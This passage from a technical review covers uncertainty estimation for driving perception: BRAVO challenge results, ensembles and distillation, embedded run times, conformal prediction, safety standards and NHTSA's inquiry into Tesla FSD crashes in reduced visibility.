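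The index rose with the size of the DINOv2 encoder, from 69.9 for the small version to 75.5 for the next size and 77.2 for the large one, but fell to 76.1 for the giant one. Even the small version beat every entry from another team.

AUPR-Error, one part of the known-class score, favours inaccurate networks, because even a random uncertainty estimate scores higher when more pixels are wrong. A PixOOD entry with an mIoU of 43.2% reached an AUPR-Error of 58.5, while the winner, with an mIoU of 76.7%, reached 40.0. The known-class score is a harmonic mean, which a low value like this pulls down sharply, so it understates how much better the accurate networks were.

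### One decoder, opposite results

Kerssies and colleagues also replaced the linear layer with a Mask2Former decoder. With the giant encoder, the two versions compare as follows.

| | Linear decoder | Mask2Former decoder |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| ECE | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Wrong pixels that pass as certain when 95% of right ones do | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| AUPR for unknown objects | 74.3% | 84.1% |
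| Ordinary pixels flagged when 95% of unknown-object pixels are | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| Known-class score | 70.0 | 49.7 |
| Unknown-object score | 83.4 | 92.1 |
| BRAVO index | 76.1 | 64.5 |

The Mask2Former version was the most accurate of all the entries and the best at finding unknown objects, but its uncertainty estimates for known classes were the worst among the DINOv2 variants. An engineer who tested only one of these two abilities would have chosen or rejected it depending on which one they tested.

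Mask2Former probably detects unknown objects better because of how it computes confidence. Softmax has to divide 100% among the 19 known classes, even for a pixel on a sofa in the lane. Mask2Former's scores need not sum to 100%, so if no mask for a known class covers the sofa strongly, all 19 can be close to zero. Kerssies and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they don't explain Mask2Former's poor confidence estimates on known classes. One possible cause is that each mask has a single set of class probabilities for its whole region. If the network labels a stretch of pavement "road", nearly every pixel in that stretch gets the same high confidence.

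Across all submissions, Vu and colleagues found no correlation between the known-class score and the unknown-object score (R = −0.05). The known-class score also includes mIoU, so this result isn't only about calibration, and many submissions were variants of a few systems. But the comparison above, which changes only the decoder, leads to the same conclusion. A good ECE on ordinary classes is not evidence that a network will detect an unknown object such as a sofa.

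Entries that did well in ACDC's rain also tended to do well in its snow (correlation 0.97) and on the artificial raindrops (0.80) and flares (0.94). The entries therefore ranked much the same on artificial damage as in real weather. Results on SegmentMeIfYouCan had almost no correlation with those in real fog, rain or snow (between −0.04 and 0.03) and only a weak one with those at night (0.37).

### An ensemble with a probable scaling error

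The McGill team averaged HMSA with one or two Mask2Former networks. These ensembles separated correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones better than any other entry. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the correct pixels, the three-network ensemble also accepted 34.7% of the incorrect ones, compared with 38.8% for the winner. However, the ensembles were very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 38.6% for two networks and 52.7% for three.

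The cause may be a small slip in processing. According to the team's description, it applied softmax to the output of every network before averaging. Mask2Former's class scores already lie between about 0 and 1. If one class has a score of 1 and the other 18 have 0, softmax gives the top class a probability of only

e / (e + 18) ≈ 13%.

If HMSA is 95% confident on a typical pixel and the ensemble labels 93% of pixels correctly, the average confidence with one Mask2Former network is 54%, which is 39 points too low. With two, it is about 40%, or 53 points too low. These gaps match the published ECE values almost exactly.

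Correctly rescaling the final confidences would not have changed the order of the pixels. With an ECE of 2%, the three-network ensemble would have scored about 74 on known classes, higher than any DINOv2 variant. Its index would still have reached only about 65, because it detects unknown objects poorly. The ranking on known classes therefore probably reflects a scaling detail more than the merits of ensembles, and a controlled experiment would avoid confusing the two.

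PixOOD is a milder case. Its confidences were concentrated in the bottom 5% of their range, so the team stretched that part to fill 80% of the range before saving the maps in the required file format. This keeps the pixels in the same order of confidence, but the resulting ECE is an effect of the stretching.

### More training data, no better scores

Training on several datasets brought no improvement over training on Cityscapes alone, which Vu and colleagues call the most surprising collective result. The best entry trained on several datasets had an index of 62.6, 15 points behind the winner.

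The evidence for a general rule is thin, because the Eindhoven team entered only the Cityscapes track and only two teams entered both tracks. The index for PixOOD with the same decoder rose from 59.4 to 60.8 when its team added BDD100K, a large set of American driving images. Its known-class score rose by six points, but its unknown-object score fell by 11. The McGill team trained one HMSA network on each of the seven datasets and averaged them. Their index rose from 36.0 to 40.6 because detection of unknown objects improved, although the known-class score fell.

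Neither test shows what would happen if a team trained the winning network on all seven datasets. Broad pretraining may already supply most of the variety that extra street images would add.

### Results since 2024

The clearest later result on the same images comes from *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025), which introduces EoMT. EoMT keeps Mask2Former's way of predicting masks but replaces the separate decoder with a set of learned vectors added to the last four layers of a DINOv2 encoder. Each vector produces one mask and its class. All three networks in the table were trained only on Cityscapes.

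| Network | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, BRAVO images | AUPR for unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, Swin encoder | 83.3% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Mask2Former, DINOv2 encoder | 84.5% | 78.0% | 68.7% |
| EoMT, DINOv2 encoder | 84.2% | 77.2% | 89.7% |

DINOv2 kept its advantage on the harder images, where two networks that were about equally good on Cityscapes differed by more than eight points of mIoU. Similar accuracy again did not mean similar detection of unknown objects, since EoMT and the DINOv2 version of Mask2Former differed by less than a point of mIoU but by 21 points of AUPR.

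Mask2Former's advantage on unknown objects was not consistent. In 2024, a DINOv2 encoder with a linear layer reached an AUPR of 76.7%, compared with 68.7% for the 2025 Mask2Former of the same size and patch size. The Mask2Former network had an extra module between encoder and decoder, so design details seem to matter more than the general idea of predicting masks.

The 2025 paper describes EoMT's confidence as much more reliable, but it tested this only on unknown objects. It reports neither ECE nor how well EoMT detects its own errors on known classes, and the mask-predicting variant failed both of these tests in 2024.

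Results on other images are less favourable to foundation models. Smith and Ferrie, who had entered the McGill ensembles, combined DINOv2 with a Mask2Former decoder in U-SEG and did not find the same lead. Landgraf and colleagues added artificial fog and rain to Cityscapes images and tested two DINOv2 networks trained on an eighth of the labels. The version that had also learned from unlabelled images kept a higher mIoU as the weather worsened, but it sometimes showed no uncertainty where it was wrong. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* likewise reports that domain shift weakens methods that filter out uncertain pixels, and calls for continuous monitoring and recalibration.

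The challenge has lost momentum. The UNCV Workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept the 2024 test images and both tracks, and added a track for networks trained only on rendered scenes. The new track would have repeated the 2019 experiment with modern networks and many more participants. The organisers opened the server in May 2025 and planned a second round for the autumn, but they do not seem to have published a results paper like the one from 2024. The UNCV Workshop of September 2026 announced no challenge in its call for papers. ELSA, the EU research network behind BRAVO, was due to end in August 2026 after a one-year extension, according to CISPA, the German research centre that coordinates it.

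### No counterpart for depth

No public challenge seems to score uncertainty in depth completion. KITTI's leaderboard ranks methods only by accuracy. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) describes a contest on robust perception with 143 teams from 85 institutions, but none of its five tracks covers depth completion.

The pNCNN and BDBF papers use their own choice of baselines and settings, and no outside group has had to reproduce their uncertainty scores on hidden labels, so those scores lack an independent check. The leaderboard also does not penalize networks that output no uncertainty, so designers have less pressure to provide it.

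The segmentation results cannot replace the missing depth-completion results. BRAVO's most useful lessons concern softmax, masks and unknown classes, which have no direct equivalent in a predicted distance. An unknown object, such as a sofa in the lane, is not a problem for depth completion if the laser hits it. The danger comes from surfaces that return no laser points and from false points caused by rain and fog, and no segmentation challenge includes either.

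A modest challenge for depth completion would be easy to organise. KITTI already withholds the reference depths of 1,000 test images, so its server could accept a map of σ with each depth map and compute AUSE and AUCE. This would test only familiar conditions, since KITTI was recorded in fair weather. MUAD has exact depth for every pixel in weather of graded severity, and organisers could sample lidar-like points from it, as Gustafsson and colleagues did with Virtual KITTI. They would also have to simulate the effect of fog on a laser beam, or the test would again pair degraded images with lidar points that the fog had not affected.

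## Run time on vehicle computers and use by the rest of the vehicle

Teams in the public challenges uploaded finished maps, so they could take as long as they liked on each image. A car's computer has to produce the maps while the car is driving. KITTI's lidar scans 10 times a second, so a computer keeping up with it has 100 milliseconds for each scan.

### Eight metres for ten runs

The smallest SAM2 network tested by Landgraf and colleagues takes 58.6 milliseconds to process one Cityscapes image, so ten runs in sequence would take 586 milliseconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 0.8 metres during one run and about 8 metres during ten. A single processor doing all ten runs would also have to skip about five scans out of six. Ten processors in parallel would cut the delay to about 59 milliseconds but would need ten times the hardware and power.

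These timings come from an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card that draws several hundred watts. A vehicle's computer has much less power available, and it also has to run detection, tracking and route planning.

Sai Sidharth D (2026), in *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation using Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems*, gives timings for a Jetson Xavier NX, a small Nvidia board running at 20 watts. A version with ResNet-50, a common mid-sized encoder, took about 106 milliseconds per image, so even a single run exceeded the budget. A lighter design took 34.6 milliseconds, and three further steps reduced that time.

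| Step | mIoU, Cityscapes | Time per image | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter network | 74.1% | 34.6 ms | 27.4 MB |
| 40% of the channels removed | 73.4% | 24.8 ms | 16.9 MB |
| 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | 72.6% | 14.2 ms | 7.1 MB |
| Further training to imitate a larger network | 73.9% | 14.2 ms | 7.1 MB |

Five runs of the final network would take 71 milliseconds and ten would take 142, so a small ensemble would fit into one lidar rotation if the board did nothing else. The network's input images have a quarter of the pixels of a full Cityscapes image, which makes distant pedestrians harder to recognise. Its only uncertainty output is its softmax probabilities, which the paper doesn't test.

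Fewer papers report how fast sampling methods run on small boards. According to *The Benefit of the Doubt* (2021), most earlier research on uncertainty estimates did not address deployment, and work on methods for small devices had barely begun.

The slowdown from sampling also depends on the processor. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) timed DeepLabV3+ on a V100, another data-centre card. The plain network took 6.3 milliseconds and eight dropout runs took 51, about eight times as long. On a laptop's main processor, eight runs took only 3.3 times as long as the plain network, but at 2.2 seconds per image they were far too slow for driving. The paper's own single-pass method, which compares each pixel's features with a learned prototype of every class, took 5.5 milliseconds on the V100.

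### Sharing parts of the network

Most attempts to reduce the computation ensembles need let the members share some of it. The ten SAM2 decoders, for example, share one encoder. They kept their advantage at marking errors in clear weather but mostly lost it in rain.

A packed ensemble places several narrow networks side by side inside one network. The cost of a convolution grows with the number of input channels times the number of output channels, so a network half as wide costs about a quarter as much. If M is the number of members and α the total width relative to one ordinary network, each member has a width of α/M and the total cost is

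M · (α/M)² = α²/M.

A packed ensemble with four members and α = 2 needs as much computation as one ordinary network. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) runs the members together through grouped convolutions, which graphics cards support directly and which keep the members' channels separate.

However, each member of a packed ensemble is a weaker network, which may be why the one Lafage and colleagues tested barely beat a plain U-Net. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) also found packed ensembles "underwhelming" on a large set of ordinary photographs, probably because the network had little spare capacity to divide.

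That paper instead runs a further network on an image only when the first network's uncertainty is close to the threshold that triggers a warning. Otherwise the first network's answer stands. This saves a lot of computation on average, but a vehicle maker has to plan for the slowest case. In heavy rain the uncertainty may be close to the threshold for most images, so the extra networks would run most often when the car has the least time to spare.

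*Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024) describes an ensemble whose members share all their weights except those in the normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values and hold a tiny share of its parameters. The ensemble therefore needs about as much memory as a single network. The chip processes the members in one pass, as a batch of copies of the image, but the amount of arithmetic still grows with the number of members, so the delay stays short only on a chip with idle capacity. Members that share so many weights can also differ less in their predictions than separately trained ones.

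The methods that need the least computation vary only the last layer. *Uncertainty in Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on Embedded Systems* (2023) adds a probabilistic last layer to already trained segmentation networks, for use on a Jetson AGX Xavier. The method records the layer's parameters at many points during extra training and computes how they vary together. One run of the network then gives a mean and a variance for every class score. Because all the variation comes after the encoder, the method probably has the same weakness in rain as the ten SAM2 decoders.

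### One network that imitates ten

Distillation limits an ensemble's computation to training, so the car runs only one network. Engineers train the ensemble, called the teacher, and then train a single network, called the student, to reproduce the ensemble's averaged output.

Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2026), in *EMUFormer*, did this for segmentation and depth together. They estimate depth from the photograph without lidar, so it isn't depth completion. Their base network is a SegFormer with one encoder and two decoders, one for classes and one for the mean and variance of the depth. Sharing the encoder alone cuts the run time from 35 milliseconds for two separate networks to 22, but it also lowers mIoU from 77.2% to 73.8%.

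The teacher is an ensemble of ten joint networks. The student has the same design as one of them and learns from four losses added together:

- the usual cross-entropy loss for the class labels;
- the Gaussian likelihood loss for the depth labels;
- the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the student's class probabilities and the teacher's averaged ones;
- the difference between the student's predicted depth variance and the teacher's total variance, on a logarithmic scale.

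The student trains on the same images as the teacher. The teacher's ten members agree too closely on images they have already seen, so a student that copied them there would learn to be overconfident. Landgraf and colleagues therefore change the colours of the images they show the teacher, which makes its members disagree more, roughly as they would on new images. Without this step, the student's uncertainty estimates were noticeably less reliable.

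| Cityscapes images | Score | One joint network | Ten joint networks | EMUFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | mIoU | 73.8% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| Clear | ECE | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Clear | Wrong class pixels marked uncertain | 59.2% | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| Clear | RMSE of depth | 7.5 m | 7.2 m | 7.0 m |
| Heaviest artificial fog | mIoU | 60.9% | 63.9% | 62.9% |
| Heaviest artificial fog | ECE | 7.8% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
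| Heaviest artificial rain | mIoU | 58.2% | 61.2% | 57.6% |
| Heaviest artificial rain | ECE | 4.5% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| – | Time per image | 22 ms | 743 ms | 22 ms |

The student matches the teacher in clear weather and nearly matches it in fog. In heavy rain, the student is as well calibrated as the teacher but segments slightly worse than an ordinary joint network trained without a teacher.

Some of these gains are smaller than they look, because a network that marks more pixels as uncertain will catch more errors. The published rates imply that EMUFormer marked about 24% of clear-weather pixels as uncertain and the ensemble about 21%. EMUFormer's ECE was 4.0% in the lightest fog, worse than the ordinary network's 3.5%, but it improved as the fog thickened. This would happen if EMUFormer were underconfident in light fog and its accuracy then fell closer to its confidence.

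The teacher's reported time of 743 milliseconds is doubtful. It is 34 times the student's 22 milliseconds, but the teacher's ten networks need only ten times the arithmetic of one. For indoor photographs, the same paper gives the teacher's speed as 4.9 images per second (about 204 milliseconds per image) in one place and 789 milliseconds per image in another. A tenfold saving is therefore more believable than a thirtyfold one. Either way, the teacher exceeds the 100-millisecond budget on an A100 and the student meets it.

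Landgraf and colleagues also adapted the student to bad weather without retraining the teacher, by training the student for about two and a half more hours on labelled images with artificial fog or rain. In the heaviest rain, mIoU rose from 57.6% to 71.5%. In the heaviest fog, the depth error fell from 8.9 to 5.5 metres, which is lower than the 7.0 metres on clear images before the extra training. Fog can't make depth easier to estimate, so part of the gain must come from the extra training itself and not from adapting to fog.

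### Two numbers instead of one

The fastest uncertainty estimate is a variance output, which adds almost no run time. In the EMUFormer experiments, a depth network with a variance output took 17.6 milliseconds. On images like those in training, it marked 47.6% of the pixels with a depth error above 25% as uncertain, and an ensemble of ten such networks marked only slightly more, 48.6%. The variance output therefore left more than half of these pixels unmarked.

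*UfM\** (2026) tested a variance output, MC dropout, evidential learning and two kinds of ten-member ensemble on indoor videos unlike the training data, and all of them were overconfident. The paper's method uses the camera's motion, rather than extra networks, to compare each new depth prediction with a compact store of earlier ones, and raises the uncertainty where they disagree. This improved the uncertainty estimates of all the methods. The paper also measured the time and energy this took on a Jetson AGX Orin at 30 watts. In traffic, a moving cyclist would also cause disagreement, so the method would need to distinguish moving objects from prediction errors.

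Evidential depth networks go one step further than a variance output and try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in one run. *EvidMTL* (2025) has four outputs per pixel: the depth μ and three numbers α, β and ν, where ν acts like a count of imagined earlier observations. In the standard formulas,

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1) and epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1)).

With α = 3, β = 2 and ν = 4, the aleatoric variance is 1 square metre and the epistemic variance is 0.25. The network is meant for building maps, and the mapping software uses the epistemic variance to weight each new depth.

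### Eight-bit numbers

Embedded chips run fastest with 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 different values. If the numbers in a layer range from −10 to 10, neighbouring values are about 0.08 apart. An error of half that distance in the log variance changes σ by only 2%, which is harmless. But class scores of 3.98 and 4.01 may be rounded to the same value, and small errors in early layers can grow in later ones.

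The loss of accuracy varies a lot. *TwinMixing* (2026) reports a loss of less than one per cent for a network that segments the drivable area and lane markings and was trained with the rounding built in. Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, converted already trained detectors that draw boxes around people and vehicles. Mean average precision, the usual score for such detectors, fell by 23% for a large detector, from 0.595 to 0.456, and by 6% for a small one, from 0.533 to 0.502, which left the large detector clearly less accurate than the small one.

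A second small detector, trained to imitate the large one, also lost 6%. Karjol and Hanna attribute its robustness to the imitation, but the other small detector was just as robust without it, so size is the more likely reason. Imitation did reduce false alarms. After conversion, 75% of the imitating detector's boxes were correct, compared with 65% for the other small detector.

Neither study measured ECE or a similar score before and after conversion. *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks* (2023) notes that rounding can change the chosen class and the confidence, and cites earlier work in which better calibrated networks tended to lose more accuracy when rounded. A temperature fitted to the 32-bit network may therefore be wrong for the 8-bit version in the car. Engineers should refit it after conversion, which takes only a few labelled images.

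### Depth completion in 20 milliseconds

The most accurate depth completion networks are too slow for a vehicle even without an uncertainty estimate. Lopez, Ferdaus and colleagues (2026) report in *EfficientPENet* that two of them, BP-Net and DMD3C, take more than 350 milliseconds per image. Their own network, EfficientPENet, takes 20.5 milliseconds and has an RMSE of 632 millimetres on KITTI's validation images. They built it for robots that inspect sewers. It uses a modern convolutional encoder for the photograph and a small, four-layer encoder for the lidar points.

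Its average absolute error is 320 millimetres, compared with about 195 for the slower networks, so it is less precise at typical pixels, though it makes fewer very large errors. Its RMSE of 632 can't be compared directly with scores on KITTI's leaderboard, which uses different images, and the paper's scores for rival networks appear to come from that leaderboard. The paper says that the network reaches its speed on a Jetson, but its timings should be treated with caution because it gives the time of an older network, PENet, as 80 milliseconds in a table and 480 in the text.

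EfficientPENet computes a confidence for each pixel but doesn't output it. One branch of the network predicts depth mainly from the photograph and the other mainly from the lidar points. Each branch also predicts a confidence, and the network averages the two depths using the confidences as weights. If the branches predict 30 and 34 metres with confidences of 0.25 and 0.75, the result is 33 metres. Lopez and colleagues never test whether low confidence goes with large errors. The pNCNN experiments showed that a confidence map can help a network predict depth and still be a poor guide to where the errors are large.

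Running the network on the image and on its mirror image and averaging the two depth maps lowers the RMSE by 12 millimetres and takes 41 milliseconds. The difference between the two maps could also serve as an estimate of uncertainty without running the network again, but the paper does not use it this way.

### A localisation filter that discounts doubtful readings

Saving time on the estimate only pays off if another part of the vehicle makes better decisions with it. Filters that track a car's position are a natural user, because they already weigh each measurement by its variance. If the filter's own estimate has a variance P and a new reading has a variance R, the estimate moves towards the reading by the fraction

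P / (P + R).

Suppose the filter's position estimate has a σ of 1 metre and a new reading is 10 metres away. The estimate moves 5 metres if the reading's σ is also 1 metre, but less than 2 centimetres if the reading's σ is 25 metres.

In *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu and Campbell (2025) tested this on real drives along a 15-kilometre route in sunshine, at night and in snow. The car finds its position by searching a database for the earlier photograph most similar to its current one and using that photograph's GPS position. A small network then predicts how wrong the position may be, based on the details that match between the two photographs and the segmentation classes of those details. A match on a parked car, for example, is weaker evidence of location than a match on a building. The method does not use the segmentation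 network's uncertainty.

| Average position error | Sun | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph search alone | 2.7 m | 25.6 m | 5.9 m |
| Filter with one error model for the whole drive | 0.8 m | 14.2 m | 1.8 m |
| Filter with one Gaussian per image | 0.7 m | 14.2 m | 1.5 m |
| Filter with a mixture of three Gaussians per image | 0.6 m | 2.8 m | 0.9 m |

At night, an uncertainty estimate for each image reduced the error by four fifths, but only when the network could predict a mixture of three Gaussians. The filter merged the three into a single variance, but the mixture still helped because a network limited to one Gaussian trains poorly when a few readings are wildly wrong, as they are at night.

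The filter's stated confidence was more reliable at night but less reliable in sunshine. At night, its 95% regions contained the true position 87% of the time, up from 80% for the filter with one error model. In sunshine the figure fell from 86% to 67%, although the position estimate was more accurate. Lane-keeping software that relied on the size of those regions would have underestimated the position error more often in sunshine.

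Rejecting doubtful readings was much riskier than giving them little weight. When the filter with the mixture ignored every reading in the outermost 2.5% of its predicted range, its average error at night rose from 2.8 to 172 metres. If a filter's estimate is wrong and its uncertainty is too small, correct readings fall far from its prediction, so it rejects them and drifts further away. In this run it rejected 32% of all readings. With a 1% limit, the error was 3.1 metres.

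### Tracking, slowing down and handing over

A tracker that uses completed depth could benefit in the same way. Suppose 100 pixels cover a cyclist 30 metres away. The depth map gives 30 metres with σ = 0.5 at 80 of them, and 37.5 metres with σ = 7.5 at the 20 along the outline. The plain average is 31.5 metres, but weighting each pixel by 1/σ² gives 30.01 metres. This gain disappears if the network also gives the outline pixels a σ of 0.5, so it depends on the ranking that AUSE measures.

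Published systems often pass depth to the rest of the vehicle without its uncertainty. Lopez and colleagues, for example, fed completed depth maps without uncertainty estimates into mapping software on a wheeled robot in a 50-metre concrete culvert. The resulting maps had about 18 times as many points per image and visibly fewer artefacts than maps made by simple interpolation, but the paper gives no measured error for them.

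Few experiments seem to have used uncertainty from segmentation or depth completion to make a simulated car slow down or call for the driver. The results of such an experiment would be easy to misread, because any car that slows down more often has fewer and milder collisions. A fair comparison would also need one car that slows down equally often at random moments and another that never does.

False alarms limit what such a trigger can do. At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour. If one normal image in a thousand sets off an alarm, the car will have 36 false alarms an hour, though many would come in clusters because successive images are alike. Requiring three flagged images in a row would remove isolated false alarms, but it would delay a genuine alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 3 metres. Karjol and Hanna cite research showing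 that too many false warnings erode drivers' trust and lead them to switch such systems off.

### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

To set a braking distance, a planner needs a range that contains the true depth with a known probability, and σ alone doesn't give one. Conformal prediction turns any uncertainty estimate into such a range, using labelled images that the network did not train on.

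Engineers first choose a score that grows with the error. For depth it can be the error in units of the predicted σ,

s = |y − μ| / σ,

computed at one randomly chosen labelled pixel in each of n calibration images. Now take a new image from the same source and a random pixel in it. Its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, because nothing distinguishes the new image from the others. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1). For a coverage of 1 − α, engineers set

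k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and take q, the k-th smallest calibration score, as the threshold. The new score is at most q with a probability of at least 1 − α. That is the same as saying that the true depth lies in the interval μ ± q · σ.

With 99 images and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q = 3, a pixel with μ = 30 metres and σ = 0.5 metres gets the interval from 28.5 to 31.5 metres. The guarantee holds even if σ is poor. For example, if every σ were four times too small, q would be four times larger. But if σ ranks errors badly, the intervals are wider than necessary on easy pixels.

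For segmentation, the score can be 1 minus the predicted probability of the correct class. The output is then the set of all classes with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q = 0.85, a pixel with 72% road, 27% pavement and 1% car gets the set of road and pavement, and a planner can treat the pixel as not safely drivable. The car's computer makes only one comparison per class at each pixel, so the method adds almost no run time.

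The guarantee covers an average over all pixels, so road pixels can make up for poor coverage of pedestrians. Engineers can fix this by calibrating each class separately, or by limiting a loss that matters more, such as the share of an image's pedestrian pixels whose set leaves out the class "person". They lower the probability that a class needs to enter the set until the average loss R on the calibration images satisfies

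(n · R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 images and a limit of 10%, R can be at most 9.1%. With a limit of 1%, R must be zero, so the network must not miss any pedestrian pixels in the calibration set. Strict guarantees therefore need many labelled images. Millions of pixels from a few images don't help much, because pixels in the same image tend to be right or wrong together.

### Why the guarantee ends where the weather changes

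The derivation depends on the new image being interchangeable with the calibration images, and fog breaks that condition. If the scores follow a Gaussian in clear weather, q is 1.64 for 90% coverage. If the errors then double in fog while σ stays the same, the intervals cover only 59% of the true depths. The same problem explains the overconfident conformal intervals in the 2023 study by Gustafsson and colleagues.

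Engineers can calibrate separately for fog, rain and night, but this requires labelled images of each and a reliable way to tell in the car which threshold applies. Even in good weather, the guarantee on KITTI covers only the kind of pixel that has a reference depth.

For depth completion, the car could recalibrate as it drives. It could hide 950 of the roughly 19,000 lidar points in each scan from the network, score the network's predictions against the hidden distances, and use the 856th smallest score as the 90% threshold for that scan. In fog the threshold would rise at once, without any labels. But hidden points usually have other laser points close by, so their errors are smaller than those in areas that no beam reaches. Fog also produces false lidar points, and the car would check its predictions against those too.

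## Safety rules and the record of vehicles on the road

Companies that put automated cars on public roads publish little about the neural networks inside them and even less about uncertainty estimates. Most of the public evidence comes from safety standards, government investigations and recall notices. Some cars already have software meant to detect when their sensors have poor visibility, and investigators have documented cases where it failed.

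### Which cars compute depth and classes

Depth completion needs scattered distance measurements, so a car without lidar or a similar sensor can't do it. Tesla's driver assistance system, marketed as Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies only on cameras, so it can only estimate depth from images. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses lidar, radar and cameras, so its cars have the right inputs. They may not need a distance at every pixel, though, because a dense lidar can locate another vehicle directly.

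Tesla and Waymo have both described networks that do related work. In 2022 Tesla presented one that divides the space around the car into small blocks and predicts from the cameras which are occupied. The nearest occupied block in a pixel's direction gives a rough distance for that pixel. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described a single network that turns camera images into driving commands and can also produce readable outputs such as occupancy. In December 2025 Waymo described a perception component that combines camera, lidar and radar data and passes objects, semantic information and learned features to the rest of the system. Neither company gave calibration scores for these outputs.

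If a separate module hands the planner a depth map, engineers can attach a σ to every pixel and the planner can use it. In a single network trained end to end, the depth or class map may be a side output used for training or debugging, and the driving decision then comes from internal features that bypass the map. The side output could have a σ of 7.5 metres on a cyclist's outline while the car drives on as if the depth were certain, or a small σ while the car drives cautiously. A good AUSE for the map would therefore be weak evidence about the driving.

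### What the rules require

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as when a working camera faces a low sun. A different standard covers faults like a severed camera cable. Under ISO 21448, engineers have to reduce the risk from known conditions that trigger such hazards and search for unknown ones. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable remaining risk.

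ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, takes a similar approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, testing, and monitoring in use, and it requires developers to support a safety argument with evidence. An AUSE or ECE value could be part of that evidence, but the developer chooses the measures and the limits.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system limited to 60 kilometres an hour to have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. The system must also detect when weather shortens this range and respond, for instance by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. The driver normally gets at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts an emergency procedure. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a driverless car to recognise its own limits and bring itself to a safe state when it reaches one, but sets no numerical standard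 for how reliably it must do so.

None of these four texts sets a pass mark for AUSE, AUCE or ECE, or requires a test on KITTI or Cityscapes. A limit in metres has a practical advantage, because inspectors can measure on a test track whether a car detects an obstacle at 46 metres. An ECE depends on the bins, the treatment of rare classes and the test images, so a manufacturer could meet an ECE limit by choosing easy streets.

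### Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has looked most closely at whether a car detected when visibility was too poor for its sensors. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in reduced visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian (The Verge, *Feds are investigating Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashes in reduced visibility*, 2024). FSD is a driver assistance system, so the person at the wheel has to supervise it and take over when it fails.

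The inquiry concerned FSD's degradation detection system, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), states that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

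A late alert is of little use. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 28 metres a second and needs about 55 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver warned one second before reaching a stationary car will hit it even with instant reactions.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed the first inquiry, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon counting", a new way of reading its cameras, eliminates the degradation that glare causes.

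On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles and added six more possibly related incidents. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). Electrek reports one death and one injury in the nine crashes, which happened in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

### Questions about a confidence value

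The regulator's next letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), comes closest to the subject of uncertainty scores. Among its 24 requests, it asks for:

- the threshold on the "confidence value" that triggers each alert to the driver;
- the time from when an obscured area comes into view until FSD recognises the problem, and from then until the alert;
- the greatest distance at which FSD can detect an object, and at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
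- the cutoffs and the numbers of right and wrong decisions for two classifiers, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker";
- how many of the images used to train and test them show fog, glare or dust.

The last two items suggest that the failsafe is a classifier trained on labelled examples of bad visibility. If so, it assesses the scene rather than the driving network's output, unlike most methods tested on KITTI and Cityscapes. A trained classifier can be quick and accurate on the kinds of fog in its training data, but it may miss kinds of degradation that nobody labelled. It could also raise an alarm in fog that doesn't impair the driving network.

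With the counts, NHTSA could compute what share of the obscured scenes the classifier detected at its cutoff and what share of its alarms were false. To check calibration, NHTSA would also need the confidence values, and it did not ask for a calibration score.

NHTSA asked Tesla about the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. Tesla must list each change since April 2023 that reduced false braking related to visibility, and state whether the change made the system miss more real cases. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence value won't help if the driver doesn't notice the warning, and NHTSA also wants Tesla's reasons for a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

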